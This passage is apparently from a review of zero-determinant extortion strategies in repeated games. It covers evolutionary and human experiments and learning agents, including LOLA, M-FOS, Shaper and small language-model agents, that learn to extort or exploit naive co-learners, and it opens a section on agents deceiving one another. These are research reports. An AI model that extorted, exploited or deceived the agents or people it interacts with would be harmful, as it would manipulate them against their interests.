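| Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 | −1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, −1 | +0.6 | rises from 0 to 0.6 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |

When these changes are added up over many rounds, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the last probability and the first, which lies between −1 and 1. So 0.1 times the extortioner's expected total, minus 0.3 times the other player's, also lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. Divided by the number of rounds, this quantity shrinks towards zero, so in the limit π₁ = 3π₂. After 100 rounds, the extortioner's expected average is within 0.1 of three times the other player's.

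The argument doesn't depend on the other player's strategy, so the result holds even if that player remembers a thousand rounds or keeps changing its approach. Press and Dyson also prove that if the same game repeats indefinitely, then for any long-memory strategy played against a memory-one opponent, some memory-one strategy would achieve the same outcome.

Other members of the family fix the opponent's payoff. For example, a player might cooperate with probability 2/3 after the opponent cooperates and 1/3 after it defects. Cooperating then lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 in that round and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 1, so the opponent averages 1 per round whatever it does. Press and Dyson show that a player can hold the opponent to any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, here 0 and 2, but can't fix its own payoff in this way.

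Control is harder in larger groups. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends the theory to games in which several players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. With more players, the extortion factor is more likely to have an upper limit.

### Why giving in pays, and what refusing costs

Cooperating with the extortioner lowers the victim's payoff by 1 immediately. In the next round it raises the payoff by 3 with probability 0.6, or 1.8 on average, for a net gain of 0.8. This is true after any history of play, so the victim's best reply is to cooperate in every round. But the victim has to look one round ahead, and if the chance of another round is below 5/9 (about 56%), the expected gain is smaller than the immediate loss.

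A victim who withholds cooperation in one round out of ten loses 0.08 per round, while the extortioner loses 0.24. If the victim never cooperates, the losses are 0.8 and 2.4. The extortioner's loss is always the victim's loss multiplied by the extortion factor, but refusing to cooperate never raises the victim's payoff while the extortioner keeps to its strategy.

| Extortion factor | Probability of cooperating after cooperation | Extortioner's payoff | Payoff of a victim who always cooperates |
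|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.26 |

Raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases the extortioner's payoff by only 0.18 but cuts the victim's profit by two thirds. As the factor grows, the extortioner's payoff never exceeds 2.67, and the victim's incentive to cooperate shrinks towards zero.

Press and Dyson claim in their title that such strategies dominate any evolutionary opponent, by which they mean one that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff without considering that the other player might also change. They tested the claim numerically in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. The opponent improved its strategy in small steps, and in all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum payoff of 3.94, while the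 opponent got 1.59.

Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, proved that the opponent can't get trapped at a strategy that no small change would improve but a larger one would. Ten runs could have missed such a trap. If the opponent keeps improving its payoff, without stopping while it can still improve or slowing down indefinitely, the extortioner eventually gets its maximum payoff. The proof covers games in which a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two defectors and less than two cooperators. The running game qualifies, since these totals are 2, 0 and 4 respectively. The result can fail outside this range. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, note that if a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two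 defectors, an extortioner can end up with less than a win-stay-lose-shift opponent.

Within its range, the claim is correct for one naive learner facing one extortioner who never changes strategy. The condition that the extortioner never changes is demanding, because once the victim always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 3 instead of 2.4 by always defecting. An extortioner that also pursues its own payoff will make this switch, and the victim will then have no reason to keep cooperating.

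A victim who suspects that the extortioner can change strategy may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody is watching. For players who both understand zero-determinant strategies, Press and Dyson suggest a treaty in which each sets the other's payoff to that of mutual cooperation. Neither can then gain by defecting, because neither controls its own payoff.

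### Extortioners in a single population

The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" in the discussion of Press and Dyson's paper because evolution requires a population, not just a single opponent that adapts. In a population, a successful strategy meets more and more copies of itself. When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each cooperates only 60% as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both earn 0.

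Extortioners earn more than unconditional cooperators only while extortioners are scarce. If they make up a share e of a large population, each averages 2.4(1 − e), since it earns 2.4 from each cooperator and nothing from other extortioners. A cooperator earns 2 from other cooperators and 0.8 from extortioners, which averages 2 − 1.2e. When extortioners make up one third of the population, both types average 1.6, compared with 2 if all cooperated. Selection returns the population to this mix if the share of extortioners rises or falls slightly. An unconditional defector would upset this balance, because it would average 2, earning 3 from each cooperator and 0 from each extortioner.

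Win-stay-lose-shift drives extortioners out, although it loses to them in every match. In the long run it earns 0.31 a round against an extortioner, who earns 0.92, but two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 2 each from one another. Even a single win-stay-lose-shift player can outscore the extortioners, because it earns 0.31 from each of them, while each extortioner earns 0.92 from it and nothing from the other extortioners. For this it must face more than three extortioners, so the population must be larger than four. Hilbe and colleagues show that, in general, the population must be larger than one plus the extortion factor.

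The success of extortion therefore depends strongly on population size. In a population of two, selection favours whoever scores higher, and an extortioner never scores lower than its opponent. In a large population, winning a match by 0.92 to 0.31 is of little use if everyone else is earning 2. Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution with all memory-one strategies available. Extortion did well only in very small populations, and with their settings it lost its advantage above about ten individuals. Larger populations evolved strategies similar to win-stay-lose-shift and earned more on average.

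Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze independently reached the same conclusion in a 2013 paper. According to Hilbe and colleagues, Adami and Hintze used the replicator equation and simulations of individual players, with the conventional payoffs, and found that zero-determinant strategies do not prevail in large populations. They also considered a way for extortioners to avoid this outcome, which is to carry a visible tag by which they recognise one another and to extort only players without it.

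With such a tag, extortioners in the running game could earn 2 each by cooperating with one another and still earn 2.4 against every unconditional cooperator. They would overtake defectors as soon as two of them could meet, and would do better than win-stay-lose-shift players once they made up about 39% of a large population. But a defector who copied the tag would earn 3 from every extortioner it met, so the advantage would last only as long as the tag was hard to copy.

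Players can also recognise each other by how they behave. Knight and colleagues developed a test for extortion that needs only a record of play. It estimates how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then measures how far these frequencies are from those of the nearest extortion strategy. In their tournament, the test confirmed that the leading strategies extorted many of the weaker entrants but not one another, a distinction that no memory-one strategy can make.

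Extortioners who can't recognise each other may still change the course of evolution. They earn 0 against defectors, as defectors do, so they can spread by chance through a population in which everyone defects. Once they make up more than 5/9 of it, an unconditional cooperator gains more from the extortioners than it loses to the defectors. Hilbe and colleagues found that adding extortioners to a population of defectors and win-stay-lose-shift players helped it escape from defection, much as adding tit-for-tat did, although the extortioners did not remain common.

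### Two populations that evolve at different speeds

An extortioner does worst against another extortioner, but it never meets one if its partners come from a separate population, as with buyers and sellers, or animals and the microbes living inside them. The remaining danger is the extortioner's own incentive to switch to constant defection once its partners have learned to cooperate.

Hilbe and colleagues studied this situation by simulating hosts and microbes, in which each host played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its own group of microbes. When the two sides evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, because each group adapted quickly to its host. But extortion later spread among the hosts, who ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the side that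 evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

The payoffs of the running game show why evolving slowly helps the hosts. Suppose the microbes always find their best reply before selection acts on the hosts. A host that always cooperates then faces constant defection and earns −1, one that always defects earns 0, a tit-for-tat host earns 2, and an extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 2.4. Selection among hosts therefore favours extortion, which earns the most once the microbes have adapted to it. A 90% share corresponds to an extortion factor of 9, which would give the host 2.57 and the microbes 0.29. If the hosts evolved as fast as the microbes, a host that switched to constant defection would earn 3 from its still cooperative microbes, and extortion would break down.

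### Generous strategies

The mathematics that permits extortion also permits its opposite. A generous strategy fixes the ratio of the two players' losses compared with mutual cooperation, and its user bears the larger loss. For a factor of 3 in the running game, the relation is

2 − π₁ = 3 (2 − π₂).

A player can enforce it by always cooperating after the other player cooperates and cooperating with probability 0.4 after the other defects. If the other player always defects, they earn 1.2 and the generous player loses 0.4. If they always cooperate, both earn 2. Switching from always defecting to always cooperating therefore earns the other player 0.8 more, the same gain as against the extortioner.

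Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortionate strategy and a generous one in a tournament in 2012. Shulman (2012) recounts in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the extortionate strategy won more matches than any other entrant except always defect, but had the second-lowest total score. The generous strategy scored slightly more than a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which did better than tit-for-tat itself. In the much larger tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, a generous zero-determinant strategy came 31st out of 204 without winning any matches, while three extortionate strategies won about 86% of their matches and finished 200th, 201st and 202nd.

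The results of a tournament depend on which strategies are entered. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, instead studied where small mutations would lead a population. They described each strategy by two numbers. The baseline is what its users earn against each other, and the slope is how much the other player's payoff rises when the user's own rises by 1. The extortioner with a factor of 3 has a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1/3, while the generous strategy has a baseline of 2 and the same slope. They found that in a large population the slope stays constant and the baseline keeps rising as long as the slope is positive, so extortioners evolve into generous players.

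Suppose that, in the running game, a mutation makes one player in a large population of extortioners slightly kinder, so that it cooperates with probability 0.66 after cooperation and 0.06 after defection. The mutant earns 0.075 a round against each extortioner, which earns 0.225, so the mutant loses every match. But the extortioners earn nothing from one another, so their average is close to zero and the mutant does better. After it has taken over, the next slightly kinder mutant has the same kind of advantage. In a population of two, where only the result of the match counts, selection pushes the baseline down instead.

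Hilbe and colleagues then removed all strategies close to extortion from this simulation. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. They had mostly reached it through the removed strategies, even though these earn the least against themselves. A population of defectors changes only by chance, and kindness becomes advantageous only after the population has drifted to a strategy with a positive slope.

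Generous populations are hard to invade. According to Hilbe and colleagues, Stewart and Plotkin showed in 2013 that a large share of generous strategies are robust, meaning selection favours no mutant over them. For example, an extortioner with a factor of 3 beats the generous player above by 1.5 to 0.5, but generous players earn 2 from each other, so in a large population the extortioner earns less than they do. But robustness is weaker than evolutionary stability, because unconditional cooperators can still spread by chance, as they do among tit-for-tat players.

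### Neighbours and unbending players

The models so far have assumed that everyone in a population is equally likely to meet everyone else. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on a grid where each interacted only with its neighbours, and on a network where a few players had very many connections. The outcome depended on how players changed their strategies. When players imitated successful neighbours, extortioners died out whenever cooperators survived, and usually only defectors remained if cooperators died out.

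When players could instead choose whichever strategy would have earned them more among their current neighbours, even if no neighbour used it, extortioners persisted and helped cooperators to survive. Without extortioners, cooperators vanished once the benefit of cooperation fell below about twelve times its cost, but with moderate extortioners some cooperators survived until the benefit was about twice the cost. Small clusters of extortioners can form by chance among defectors. In the running game, a player surrounded by four extortioners with a factor of 3 earns 3.2 a round by always cooperating and nothing by defecting or extorting, so cooperators can appear inside these clusters. Imitators can't switch to cooperating there, because they have no cooperator nearby to copy.

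Chen and colleagues study unbending strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands and does best by asking for an equal split. Their example is PSO Gambler, which an optimisation algorithm produced. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after being exploited and with probability 0.12 after mutual defection.

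In the running game, an extortioner with a factor of 2 would average 0.80 against PSO Gambler. A factor of 3 would earn it 0.71 and a factor of 10 only 0.64, whereas a higher factor always earns more against an unconditional cooperator. A tit-for-tat player who opened with cooperation would earn 2 against PSO Gambler. Resisting extortion also lowers PSO Gambler's own payoff. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, it earns 0.24, when it could have had 0.80 by giving in.

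Chen and colleagues placed unconditional cooperators, extortioners and PSO Gambler on a grid, using the conventional payoffs. Extortioners who demanded enough made up half the population in the long run when PSO Gambler was absent, but they could not dominate when it was present, however much they demanded. At an extortion factor of 4, PSO Gambler was the most common strategy and extortioners held less than a third of the grid. The model did not include unconditional defectors, which would thrive on the unconditional cooperators. PSO Gambler does nothing to remove those cooperators because it only ties with them.

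### Extortion against people

People need not behave like naive learners. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students at two German universities each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The instructions didn't say how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. The students would have earned most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced. If they had done so, the extortionate programs would have earned more than the generous ones.

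| Program | Factor | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortioners in only 34.2%. Students facing strong extortion earned about 13 cents a round, while those facing strong generosity earned about 28. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one out of 30 facing a generous program. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

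Hilbe and colleagues think that a wish for fairness may explain much of this, and more than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. Simple reciprocity could produce a similar pattern. The students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% after it had defected. A player who responds in this way moves towards mutual defection with an extortionate partner and towards cooperation with a generous one. The generous programs also began by cooperating, while the extortionate ones began by defecting. The experiment shows that people resist extortion even when it costs them money, but not whether they do so out of resentment or reciprocity.

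D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also attempted extortion, but succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt destroyed cooperation.

Rewards for finishing ahead change this behaviour. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% with it. When only one player in each pair could win it, 10 of the 18 eligible players did. Players whose results resembled extortion did not become more cooperative later in the game, even though their partners defected to punish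 them. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in the group without one, but the bonus more than made up the difference. Becks and Milinski inferred these strategies from patterns in the payoffs of selected players, and they acknowledge that the data do not strictly prove extortion in pairs where both could win.

Groups may even choose extortioners to represent them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which groups elected representatives to negotiate contributions to a shared target. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who behaved like extortioners by getting the other groups to cover what their own group did not pay.

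Power over the partner can make extortion profitable without any bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger player in some groups could replace a partner. The study classified 13 of these stronger players as extortioners and 16 as not. The extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds, compared with 59.2% for their partners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1 cents and the stronger players who were not extortioners earned 22.1 cents. A partner who refuses to cooperate under these conditions risks losing both the small profit that the extortioner leaves and their place in the game.

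## Learning agents that extort other learners

Theorists worked out the extortion strategies described so far, and experimenters programmed them into computers. Learning algorithms can also discover such strategies by trial and error, even though no one programmed them to extort. This happens when training rewards an agent for influencing how its partner learns.

### Naive learners and opponent shaping

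Most learning methods assume that the link between actions and rewards stays the same during training, but this is false when another agent is learning too. Suppose that an agent in the running game always defects, and that its partner starts out always cooperating but learns from experience. After each episode, meaning one complete repeated game, the partner cooperates 5 percentage points less often. Defection then earns the agent 3 a round in the first episode, 1.5 in the eleventh and nothing from the twenty-first onwards. The reward falls because the agent's own defection teaches its partner to stop cooperating.

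After each episode, a naive learner moves its parameters in the direction that would raise its own payoff most if the other agents stayed the same. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) note in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that two naive learners typically end up always defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent trained in opponent shaping, called a shaper, chooses its actions for their effect on how another agent learns.

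### How a shaper arrives at extortion

Developers score a naive learner on one episode at a time, but they score a shaper on its total payoff over a long series of episodes, during which its partner keeps learning. Training adjusts the shaper's parameters only after the series ends, and a new series then begins with a new partner. Developers don't explicitly reward extortion, but a policy that teaches the partner to cooperate gets a higher total payoff than one that doesn't.

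Suppose that in the running game the partner can adjust only y, the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates. The shaper cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The partner then earns (3p − 1)y a round and the shaper earns (3 − p)y. If p is above 1/3, the partner's payoff rises with y, so it learns to cooperate more. A higher p makes the partner learn faster but leaves the shaper with a smaller share of the gain.

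In the following table, the partner starts with y = 0 and changes y by 0.05 × (3p − 1) after each episode, but y cannot exceed 1. The last three columns give the shaper's average payoff per round over series of different lengths.

| p | Extortion factor | Change in y per episode | 20 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (tit-for-tat) | +0.10 | 1.45 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
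| 0.6 | 3 | +0.04 | 0.91 | 2.09 | 2.37 |
| 0.4 | 13 | +0.01 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| 0 | none (always defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 20 episodes, tit-for-tat is the best of these policies because the partner learns fastest against it. Over 100 episodes, an extortion factor of 3 earns more, and over 1,000 episodes, a factor of 13 earns more. Making the partner learn ten times faster has almost the same effect as making the series ten times longer, so in this model quick learners suffer the harshest extortion. The hosts that evolved more slowly than their microbes had the same kind of advantage as an extorter facing a quick learner.

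A shaper can do even better if its policy can vary from one episode to the next. Once the partner always cooperates, the shaper could defect for two episodes, play tit-for-tat for one, and repeat this cycle. It would earn 3, 2.85 and 1.8, an average of 2.55. The partner would earn −1, −0.95 and 1.8, an average of −0.05, which is less than it could get by always defecting. A true extortioner leaves its victim a small profit, but this shaper can take even that because the partner always adapts to the previous episode rather than the current one.

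### From LOLA to Model-Free Opponent Shaping

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the best-known early method. A LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner and calculates the partner's next update. It then adjusts its own parameters to raise the payoff it will get after that update.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, splits this adjustment into three parts. With p = 0.5 and y = 0.1 in the example above, the naive part, which treats y as fixed, is −0.1 because returning cooperation lowers the agent's payoff. The part that anticipates the partner's next step is −0.025, because the partner is about to cooperate slightly more and returning this will lower the agent's payoff further. The shaping part is +0.375, because a higher p makes the partner's next step larger. The total is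 +0.25, so a LOLA agent raises p where a naive learner would lower it. But once y exceeds 0.35, the total becomes negative and the agent starts to return less cooperation. The agent looks only one update ahead, so it undervalues what it could gain from the partner later.

Two LOLA agents often learned tit-for-tat when they trained together. But LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, and each agent wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Lu and colleagues addressed both problems with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which learns by trial and error how to influence a partner over 100 updates. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents still had access to each other's current strategies, but not to the rules for updating them.

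Their version of the game, like those in the next two experiments, is equivalent to one in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each player then gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The table gives average payoffs on this scale.

| Partner of M-FOS | M-FOS | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA, with M-FOS trained by a genetic algorithm | 1.27 | −0.09 |
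| LOLA, with M-FOS trained by a policy-gradient method | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner mostly cooperated. It then alternated between defection and something close to extortion, much like the three-episode cycle above, and the partner earned less than it would have from mutual defection. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that could see its next strategy and play a nearly perfect reply. With no delay to exploit, M-FOS settled on a policy close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy and earned 1.29. As far as Lu and colleagues know, it was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of strategy.

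The two results against LOLA show how hard such encounters are to predict. Both versions of M-FOS were maximising their own payoff, in the same game with the same payoffs and against the same learning rule. They differed only in the method used to search for a policy, yet one exploited LOLA and the other cooperated with it.

### When shapers meet each other

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, investigated why shapers exploit naive learners but often cooperate with one another. They began with memory-one strategies in an indefinitely repeated game, where they could calculate every payoff and direction of improvement exactly.

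Shapers that trained against naive learners became extortioners, even if they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues compared 64 of the learned strategies with the formula for zero-determinant extortion and found that they fitted it far better than random strategies did. The fit was not exact. Press and Dyson's extortioner seeks the highest payoff after its victim has finished adapting, whereas these shapers also counted their payoffs while the victim was still adapting.

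When two of the trained extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Extortioners earn nothing from each other, so either gains by becoming slightly more cooperative. If both do so, each gains more, and further steps in the same direction bring further gains. Extortioners in a large population become more cooperative for the same reason.

Two unconditional defectors cannot escape defection this way, because each loses by cooperating with the other. Shapers therefore have to learn to extort before they can learn to cooperate, and in these experiments they needed naive partners to learn extortion. Over 32 runs, mixed groups of naive learners and shapers reached cooperation, while groups of only shapers kept defecting. In a group of only shapers, no agent changes strategy during a series of episodes, so none can discover that returning cooperation teaches a partner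 to cooperate.

Naive learners also change which strategies are equilibria. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium in the ordinary repeated game, but not in the mixed group, where a defector gains by starting to reciprocate naive partners' cooperation. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either, because naive learners learn faster against a slightly different strategy. The shapers that adopted such strategies still cooperated fully with each other.

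This explanation also accounts for LOLA's mixed record. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents end up cooperating. If it looks 20 updates ahead, each agent shapes a simulated learner that has moved far from the real partner. Both agents then try to extort each other, so cooperation breaks down and both earn little.

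Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks that had to learn from sampled games. Each series had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Naive learners updated after every episode, and shapers only after all 20. A shaper met a naive learner 75% of the time and another shaper otherwise, and had to infer from its opponent's play which type it faced. In all five runs, the shapers learned to extort naive learners and to cooperate with each other. Against naive learners, they defected little at first and more towards the end of the series, when there was less future cooperation to lose.

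The same networks ended in general defection when trained with the M-FOS rule, because it gave too much weight to the payoff from the current episode. Each naive learner updated on 16 parallel games, so a shaper's behaviour in any one game had only a sixteenth of the influence on the update. The method of Meulemans and colleagues corrects for this by giving the current episode's payoff one sixteenth of the weight. M-FOS doesn't, so immediate gains outweigh the benefits of teaching the partner.

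They also tested a small grid game called CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. A player can also freeze the other for five time steps. Shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but the partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the rival methods. Two shapers shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often.

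### Extortion and cooperation within a single game

In all these experiments, the naive learners updated often and the shapers rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small neural networks with a memory of the whole 100-round game. Each agent therefore changes quickly within a game, by responding to what has happened so far, and slowly between games, as training adjusts its parameters.

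Every agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy with five randomly drawn probabilities, including one for the opening move. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues trained them with two methods. A2C, a standard method, reinforces moves that turn out better than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict how the game will continue, simulates the next 15 rounds and favours the moves that lead to higher payoffs. With both methods, agents converged on cooperation across ten runs.

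The agents ended up defecting against each other when the experimenters removed the random strategies. The same happened when the experimenters kept those strategies but told each agent at the start of a game what kind of partner it was facing.

To explain these results, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages, first training an agent against random strategies only. No fixed strategy works well against such partners. Suppose that each partner in the running game reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating with one random probability after cooperation and another after defection. Cooperating is the better choice if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/3, which is true of two partners in nine. The agent has to find out during the game which kind of partner it has. The trained agent did so, and within a single game it moved towards the best reply to each strategy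 the researchers tested.

This ability made the agent vulnerable to extortion. An extortioner who cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and never after defection looks the same as a random partner with those probabilities, and the best reply to either is to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With PPI, it earned about 0.9, slightly less than from mutual cooperation but still more than its victim.

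Weis and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, pressure from one led the other to cooperate more, and training between games reinforced the change. With PPI, the pair became cooperative. With A2C, the pair also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs it later fell back into defection, which they attribute to unstable training.

In the full experiment, random partners keep the agents adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion then turns into cooperation. This sequence explains why labelling partners destroys the effect. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate rule for learners, and it no longer has to treat them as strangers who might repay cooperation.

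Every agent in every version of the experiment was trying to maximise its own payoff, so a forecast based on the agents' goals would miss all of this. A readiness to extort leads to exploitation if the partner adapts without shaping in return, but can lead to cooperation if both agents shape each other. To predict the outcome, an analyst would have to know which partners the agents met in training and whether the agents can tell those partners apart.

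Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could produce cooperation among much larger models, which already adapt within a conversation and train on varied material. So far they have shown it only for two small networks in one game. The game's fixed length of 100 rounds is a particular reason for caution, because when players know which round is last, cooperation can break down from that round backwards. They say that 100 rounds approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but this may not hold for larger ones.

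### Larger games, more players and language models

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, a simpler successor to M-FOS that uses a single network to remember both the current episode and earlier ones. The paper tested Shaper in grid games where cooperating takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping benefited both sides almost equally. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, while naive learners paired with each other earned between 5.6 and 7.

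In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Shaper earned 4.6 in this game and its partner lost 3.4. Khan and colleagues consider the game a poor test because simple strategies can shape a partner in it. An older method that looked only at the current state of the game exploited its partner even more successfully than Shaper did. Shaper shared the gains with its partner in the other game, even though both games reproduce the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

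Shaping becomes harder with more players. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five. A single shaper exploited its partners in every type of three-player game tested. With more players its success varied, and it did worst in games that reward cooperation only if most of the group cooperates. In the group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.

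Meulemans and colleagues found, by contrast, that shapers cooperated with one another but extorted naive learners. Their shapers met one partner at a time and could treat each differently. Mutual shaping did not lead to cooperation in the group game, possibly because a player who withholds cooperation to punish one partner also punishes all the others.

Another method, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent evaluates its own actions. An agent that has recently done better than expected favours actions that also benefit the other agents, while one that has done worse favours actions that harm them. This builds a form of reciprocity into the learning rule. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method works with more than two agents, and when agents observe only part of their environment and choose from a continuous range of actions.

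In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. They trained copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to play games by producing a single letter each round. A naive learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds, and the shaper only after five episodes. The shaper's instructions included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could track how its partner was changing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners defected and earned 1 each, while a shaper earned 3.96 and its naive partner 0.1. The shaper went beyond extortion to exploitation, since its partner would have earned more from mutual defection. In games where both players gain by coordinating, shaping improved the result for both. Both models were trained throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deployed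 model would shape a partner without such training.

Mutual shaping can also leave both agents much worse off. In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose 100 if neither does. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents did well against naive learners in this game, earning 0.94 out of a possible 1, by committing to drive straight ahead. When two LOLA agents played each other, both drove straight ahead and lost an average of 86 each. Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into cooperation because giving way to an extortioner raises a player's own score and can be done gradually. In Chicken, a player loses a hundred times as much in a single collision as they can earn by winning.

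Developers who see this danger may still choose such algorithms. Hutter compared LOLA with a more cautious variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, in a game where each player gains by claiming more but both lose if their combined claims are too large. Two cautious agents did better than two LOLA agents. But a LOLA agent exploited a cautious one, and each developer did better by choosing LOLA, whatever the other chose. Choosing a learning algorithm was therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hutter expects competing developers to choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

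## Deception under competition

A shaper influences its partner by changing the payoffs of the partner's moves. Agents that exchange messages can also influence one another by changing what the others believe. An extortioner's victim can do best by giving in even when it fully understands its position, but an agent that discovers it is being deceived can usually protect itself by ignoring the messages. The amount of deception in a population therefore depends on the receivers as well as the senders.

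Deception means sending signals that produce false beliefs in others because doing so benefits the sender. A signal can be a sentence, a price or a flashing light.

### Error, silence and expected bluffs

A seller who tells a buyer that a phone case is waterproof, wrongly believing it, gives the buyer a false belief by mistake. The claim is deceptive if the seller makes it because it wins customers. One way to tell them apart is that a deceptive seller would drop the claim if it stopped winning customers, while a mistaken one would keep repeating it until corrected.

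A seller who doesn't mention that the case scratches easily has sent no signal, and the buyer remains ignorant. But silence can mislead when the buyer has reason to expect disclosure. For example, if a form asks for known defects, a buyer will take an empty box to mean there are none.

Bluffing that everyone expects is a borderline case of deception. Poker players know that some large bets come from weak hands, and they judge every bet accordingly. A bluff may make an opponent fold the better hand, but it doesn't mislead anyone about how reliable bets are. Bluffing would be deceptive in a negotiation where both sides had agreed to state their real limits.

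People usually think of a deceiver as someone who intends another person to believe something the deceiver doesn't believe. It is hard to say whether a simple robot has beliefs or intentions, but deception can also be defined by behaviour. A robot counts as having a false belief if it reacts to a signal as it would to a situation that doesn't exist, for instance by driving towards a light as if food were there. The robot sending the signal counts as intending this if such reactions benefited the sender and so made the signal more common, through selection or learning.

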